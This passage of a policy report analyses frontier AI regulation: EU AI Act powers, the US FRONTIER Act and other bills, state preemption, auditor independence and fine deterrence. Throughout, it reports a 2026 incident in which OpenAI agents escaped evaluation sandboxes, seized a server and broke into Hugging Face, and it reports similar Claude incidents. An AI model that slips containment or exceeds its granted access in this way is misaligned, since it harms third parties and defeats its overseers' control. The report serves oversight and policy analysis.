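| Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Call for safeguards | If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Call for the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
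| Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the provider breaks its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access to the model or ignores a measure the Commission has called for |

The provider can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. It doesn't need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and build a case, often while people are already using the model.

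The Act also lets the Commission talk to the provider before requesting any measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding. The company's promises then become enforceable, much like those in an FTC settlement, but the company need not have deceived anyone first. This may be the Act's most useful clause for quickly turning a voluntary safety commitment into law.

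### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler saw the process at first hand because his law firm represents model providers. However, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.

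In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. More than 30 companies received requests. Mondaq reports that figure for the second set, while Arab 48 describes more than 30 companies answering questions about safety and security, so it is unclear how many had to explain their safeguards. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they include Chinese companies and developers of some of the most advanced models.

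The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". When the EU investigates AI systems rather than general-purpose models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For providers of general-purpose models, the Act's penalties cover failing to answer as well as misleading replies, so it would be unwise to treat the letters as optional.

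The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes them as a step before any formal investigation. Ten days later, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

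The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. In early December, the August requests were the only publicly known formal enforcement step. The Commission hadn't announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a restriction on any model.

Four months is too short to show whether the European Commission will use its strongest powers. It has been willing to punish a large US company under another law, the Digital Markets Act, fining Google a total of €890 million in July, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Withdrawing a model that thousands of European businesses depend on would be a much harder decision.

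### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day. The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's computing threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

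| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any, if it has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year, register |
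| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed verifier assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending covers some well-funded companies that California's revenue threshold misses. But a company has to meet both tests, so one with almost no sales would still escape most of the duties. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a mistake if better training methods make smaller models dangerous.

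That regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following an almost empty one. The Justice Department could seek $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, and could also seek a court order to comply, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide. State attorneys general who had opted in could do the same.

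The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could cite that benefit to justify a substantial risk, and the bill has no method for weighing the two. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them as part of the verifier's licence.

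At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do about any problems, and the verifier would then say whether that was enough. But the bill has no express penalty for failing to fix a problem. The Under Secretary's regulations might require some corrections. If they didn't, a model with inadequate safeguards could stay on sale unless it was dangerous enough for an emergency order.

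### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors and, by default, cover modified versions of the model, so the developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly or selling it.

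According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order under this power would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

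The bill defines "imminent" more broadly than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A Secretary could argue that any model that poses a material risk today poses a "present" one, even if disaster is unlikely this year, but a court might require more urgency. The drafters should specify which reading they intend, because a developer can't plan around a power this uncertain and a cautious Secretary might not use it.

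The attack on Hugging Face shows how much difference the choice could make. Under the bill, losing control of a model is a reportable incident even if it does no harm, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its escaped agents within 72 hours of realising what had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, reaches the same conclusion but adds that the government could "still only act on large events". Breaking into one company's systems falls far short of $1 billion in damage, so to act, the Secretary would have had to find that the agents might go on to cause a catastrophe and defend that finding at a hearing.

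### Proposals to block or ban models

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a broader duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in court. By mid-September the negotiators hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That disagreement matters because a duty to design products with a goal in mind means little unless someone tests whether they meet it.

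Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

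The definition of superintelligence is so broad that a prosecutor could argue it covers some models already on sale. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports narrower criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test, though "speed up" would still need a numerical threshold.

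| Proposal | Power over the model | Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department suspends or restricts it | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, with Trahan revising it |
| Senate draft | Government blocks its release | The model is judged unsafe | Under negotiation when last reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI | Superintelligence for the ban; the pause lasts until an agency is ready | Introduced in both houses |
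| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department orders emergency action | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests it before release | A computing threshold | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That duty would be useful under any of the other bills, since a developer can comply with an order to suspend a model only if it is able to shut the model down. The last row comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which describes the compulsory testing programme that Senators Josh Hawley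 and Richard Blumenthal proposed.

### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will lose control of the committee, and Thune will lose control of the Senate schedule.

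The results make a federal law more likely but far from certain. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry down. In the legislative framework it published in March, the White House asks Congress to address issues such as child safety, electricity prices and censorship. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) doesn't mention catastrophic risk in its list of the framework's aims.

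AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas should go into a final bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a state legislator and a privacy advocate at a Washington conference on 1 December both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier because voters care more and the states have put pressure on Congress.

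### Whether states may go further

Preemption of state law may be the hardest thing to agree on. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

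A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

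Political pressure may have achieved more than these legal theories. Colorado weakened its law in May before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. In February the White House called a Utah frontier safety bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

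In the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. More than 200 state legislators objected to the three-year bar. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

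The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would preempt less state law. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date, so the bar may last much longer than the one in the draft. The word "new" could mean that existing state laws would survive, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at.

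On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her revision would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

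Supporters of a single national standard say that conflicting state rules are expensive, particularly for small businesses. The argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak for frontier safety laws, because those laws share much of their wording and put their heaviest duties on a handful of very large companies. A better reason for a federal law is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposes broad preemption but said at the December conference that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

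A national standard could also remove protections by accident. California bans false safety statements wherever a developer makes them, but the FRONTIER Act bans them only in the report that accompanies a model. If the bill displaced California's rule, a developer would face less legal risk for lying about its voluntary safety policy.

A floor avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which law is stricter. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. It is harder to compare a state law that requires two audits a year with a federal law that requires one but has much larger fines. Trahan could avoid some disputes by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws, so that a state's requirement for a second audit would survive even if its fines were lower.

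### Does government know enough?

Regulators would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate when even the developers don't fully understand them. AI companies can also pay their experts far more than a government can. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned at the December conference whether existing US agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said legislators would first have to define what an audit measures.

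Governments can bring in some of this expertise. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts and is building secure environments where it can test models itself. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers and let them subcontract specialised work. The power to demand internal test results also closes part of the knowledge gap, because the regulator doesn't have to rediscover everything the developer already knows.

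The best answer is to make the developer prove that its model is safe, as drug companies must with a new medicine. A regulator then needs only enough expertise to find flaws in the developer's case. Neither the AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires this. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can call for extra safeguards against a systemic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify each emergency order. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays available. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it makes the regulator's task hardest when the regulator knows least.

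### Laws are slow and models are fast

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before those powers began.

The FRONTIER Act would take time too. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due at the end of 2027 and the first frameworks in July 2028. If the first verifier got its licence in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until autumn 2029. Developers would probably have released several generations of models by then.

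A legislature can reduce the delay by putting lasting duties in the statute and leaving technical details to regulations. The FRONTIER Act does this for frameworks, and the Under Secretary would review their minimum requirements every year. The summary mentions no waiting period for emergency orders, so they could protect people while the slower parts of the system were being set up. A company can strengthen its safety policy much faster than a legislature can change a law, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly.

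### Will the companies write the rules?

Large companies often shape the rules meant to restrain them. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The FTC's chairman had the danger of such influence in mind when he accused the companies seeking an antitrust exemption of "moat-digging".

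The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so they seem unlikely to protect those companies from competition by start-ups, which would have fewer duties. The bill would also require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on that independence every year. But it would shield a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would remove one of the verifier's main reasons to be thorough.

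Political influence could be a bigger problem than compliance costs. The Commerce Department would decide whether to suspend a powerful company's model. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the department spent months investigating a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the report doesn't prove otherwise.

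State attorneys general could provide a check because they don't answer to the Secretary of Commerce, but the bill weakens this check by giving federal lawsuits priority. While the Justice Department was suing a developer, no state could start its own case over the same violations, and any state case already filed would have to wait. An administration friendly to the developer could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the states object to a settlement before a judge approves it. Self-regulation offers no such remedy, because companies write all the rules.

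### Borders

An American suspension order wouldn't stop a Chinese developer, and an EU recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. A company could also keep its best models out of Europe. Trump sees AI as critical to international competition, and opponents of regulation argue that countries with strict rules would lose their influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

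This argument is stronger against some rules than others. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so a US law would apply to them directly, and moving thousands of employees and several enormous data centres abroad is difficult. The EU has about 450 million people, which gives even foreign companies a good reason to comply, and the Commission sent its August requests to Chinese companies too. A duty to test models and report incidents would also do little to reduce a developer's lead over foreign rivals.

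A long pause is different because a country that stops alone may fall behind. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But their ban would start without waiting for other countries, and the summary doesn't explain what would happen if those efforts failed.

### What the next government can undo

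In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies also had to describe how they protected the models' weights and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending a legal duty that many people had seen as the beginning of federal AI regulation.

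If Congress passed a statute regulating AI, a president couldn't revoke it. Congress would have to repeal it, and the Senate's filibuster would make that almost as hard as passing it. Weakening the EU's AI Act requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

But a statute depends on the people who enforce it. A president who disliked the FRONTIER Act could choose a Secretary of Commerce who would never issue an emergency order, or an Under Secretary who would approve lenient verifiers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, US courts have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an unwilling Secretary could leave that power unused for years.

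Congress could make neglect harder by setting deadlines that courts can enforce. It could also require the Secretary to respond publicly, within a fixed time, whenever a verifier refers a dangerous model. The bill already lets state attorneys general sue over missing frameworks and audits, which gives those duties some protection from an unwilling administration, but it doesn't let states suspend a model.

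## Detecting a breach and setting the penalty

A regulator willing to use its powers still has to find out that a developer has broken a duty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face made the first public announcement. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier but hadn't understood them.

### From first signs to disclosure

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows who knew what, and when.

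| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried to get past the network restrictions during a training run, and failed. |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the evaluation continue. |
| 5 July | After a server crash, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and tightened its controls. |
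| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies made the connection when OpenAI found some stolen credentials, asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

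OpenAI took about 55 days from the first sighting by staff to understand what had happened, and it told the public a day later. The delay came from failing to recognise the problem, not from deciding to hide it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant.

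A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have achieved little if it had run from 20 July. If it had run from 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. New York's law won't require a formal finding before the deadline starts to run, so a regulator there could argue for the earlier date. But an incident that has hurt nobody may not count under the state laws.

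After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found a similar problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them.

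California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists a hack of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure, so the public learned of it at least three weeks after it happened. California's SB 53 would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning, because incident reports under the law go to a state office, not to the owner of the affected system.

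### What each channel can see

| Channel | What it sees | Who pays | Can it publish? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | Whatever the company has noticed | The company | Yes, if the company wants to | The company can |
| Incident report to a state | Events that meet the legal definition | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Rarely in full | No |
| Whistleblower | Their own part of the work | The employer | The law mainly protects reports to officials | No |
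| External auditor | Records and controls that the company shows it | Usually the company | Often only a summary | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Some of what employees see | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | Yes, with limits | No |
| Government tester | Models that the developer supplies | Taxpayers | Some results | Only if it is also a regulator |
| Victim | Damage to its own systems | The victim | Yes | Only the attack on itself |

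The first two channels depend on the company. Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents, for example, comes from OpenAI's reports to his office. It counts the losses of control that OpenAI noticed, so a developer with worse monitoring could have reported fewer. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, though officials will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

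Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out, but they may lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. SB 53 doesn't protect employees' reports to outside evaluators.

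Government testers have more expertise than most outsiders, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI as voluntary.

A test just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and so benefits from this argument, but OpenAI's dates support the argument. The first attempt happened during training, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

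### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can see a breach and still have a reason not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

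The experiment suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who hires them, although it changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will let each developer choose its own auditor.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has an obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American Conservative wrongly described this as a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture. The fee at risk may be much smaller, but Accenture could also lose other business by being a difficult evaluator. A group of evaluators argued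 in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant commercial dealings with the developer.

Better methods can reduce some conflicts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential testing in which, as Google DeepMind staff put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer can't train its model to pass questions it has never seen. MINT Research also describes four levels of assurance defined by AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026. Publishing an audit's level would help readers tell a brief check from a deep one, though it wouldn't make the auditor independent.

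### What became of employee-level access

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies had signed agreements by early December, but the terms varied widely.

| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask for narrow kinds of information to come out |
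| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models and approved employees | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and selected tests | Its own report, subject to redaction, with no results on models used only in-house |

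METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team. Anthropic can remove information such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. METR had already gained some independence that spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication.

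Capacity is the main weakness. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, but he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigation at OpenAI after the July attack had only three outside researchers, who spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than people.

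OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that their access falls well short of an employee's. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more people.

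Some of OpenAI's terms are better than critics suggest. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce isn't taking any payment, and will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

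But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, and such a model drove the July attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI had already asked outside assessors for time to fix a problem before publication, in principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a broken promise.

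The most important criticism for enforcement is Mowshowitz's point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models, but an attorney general who wants to know whether the company skipped a required test would still have to ask OpenAI.

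### When a fine deters

A company that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if breaking it is likely to cost more than it brings in. A fine therefore deters a breach when

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the size of the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and a 20% chance of paying a penalty if it skips a required test. Skipping the test lets it release a model early and gain 5% of one month's turnover, or about $83 million. The two fines below are California's maximum for one violation and the EU's maximum as a percentage of turnover.

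| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fine | $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue | $600 million, or 11 days of revenue |
| Expected cost at a 20% chance | $0.2 million | $120 million |
| Gain from the breach | $83 million | $83 million |
| Expected result for the company | About $83 million ahead | About $37 million behind |

The $1 million fine would not deter the breach even if the company were certain to pay it, because the company would still be $82 million ahead. If the chance of having to pay were 20%, only a fine above about $417 million, or 2.1% of turnover, would deter the breach.

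The larger fine deters the breach, but only narrowly. Suppose the 20% chance is the product of a 50% chance that someone notices the breach, a 50% chance that the regulator then brings a case, and an 80% chance that it wins. If the chance of noticing falls to 30%, the overall chance falls to 12% and the expected cost to $72 million, so the breach is profitable again. A developer can therefore make even a very large fine less of a deterrent by being difficult to inspect.

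The 3% fine is also a maximum. If the regulator usually imposed half of it, the expected cost would be $60 million, which is too little to deter early release. And if early release were worth 8% of a month's revenue instead of 5%, the gain would be $133 million, and even the full fine would not deter it.

These results don't depend on the $20 billion, because both the percentage fine and the assumed gain grow with the company. A fixed fine deters less as the company grows.

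### Repeated violations

Small fines can add up if a court finds many violations. If a company has a 20% chance of having to pay, fines of $1 million each would start to deter the $83 million breach once the court counted 417 violations. New York's higher rate for later violations would reduce that number to 140. How a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the fine the law sets for each one.

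The penalty in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*; IBTimes UK). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or less than 11 minutes of revenue for the company in the example. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

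### Reputation and self-reporting

Bad publicity can cost a company more than the fine, and it doesn't require a court victory. If the example company had a 40% chance of exposure, losing about 1% of a year's revenue to worried customers would cancel its expected gain. But that estimate depends on customers having a safer company to switch to. Anthropic has found similar incidents of its own, so OpenAI's customers may see little reason to move there.

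Penalties and bad publicity can also discourage the reports that regulators depend on. OpenAI told the Attorney General about its losses of control, and he then quoted the number in a press statement about suing the company. He was entitled to do so, but it may make other developers more reluctant to report.

A law can reduce this problem by punishing hidden incidents much more heavily than reported ones. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught hiding an incident, it will be tempted to stay silent unless the penalty for hiding it is more than five times the penalty it would face after reporting it, or more than $50 million if the penalty after reporting would be $10 million. US aviation regulators go further for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days.

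### Orders to stop

An order to suspend a model can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose the untested model brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, or $333 million a month. A three-month suspension would cost the developer $1 billion in revenue, so a 20% chance of one has an expected cost of $200 million. That exceeds the $83 million gain from the breach and would deter it without a fine. At the same 20% chance, a suspension would need to last about 38 days to outweigh the gain.

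The regulator has to be willing to order a suspension, though, and a suspension also hurts customers who did nothing wrong. Requiring approval before release avoids some of that harm, because nobody depends on the model yet. It also removes most of the developer's reason to skip the test, since the developer can't lawfully earn anything from an untested model.

No outside evaluator could have ordered a stop during the events of May to July, and the new embedded evaluators still can't. The European Commission did not gain the power to restrict models until 2 August.

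### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Fines have the same ceiling as negligence damages, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the example company could raise $200 billion by selling everything it owned, it would treat a $5 trillion fine as a $200 billion fine. Any money that went toward the fine would also be unavailable to compensate victims.

It is much more practical to penalise the breach before it causes any harm. To deter a company from skipping a test, the fine has to outweigh only the gain from skipping it, not the damage from a possible disaster. In the example, that means a fine above $417 million, which the company can afford. A regulator can collect it before a disaster harms the public or makes the company insolvent.

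Even a well-designed fine mainly deters deliberate choices. Bonta blames the July attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, larger penalties might have changed that culture. But the decision of 27 June looks more like a misjudgement by on-call staff than a calculation about profit. To prevent that kind of mistake, a company needs a rule that leaves less to their judgement:

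"If an agent reaches any system outside its test environment without permission, staff stop every run of that model within one hour. Only a named officer outside the research team may restart the model, and only after informing the outside evaluator."

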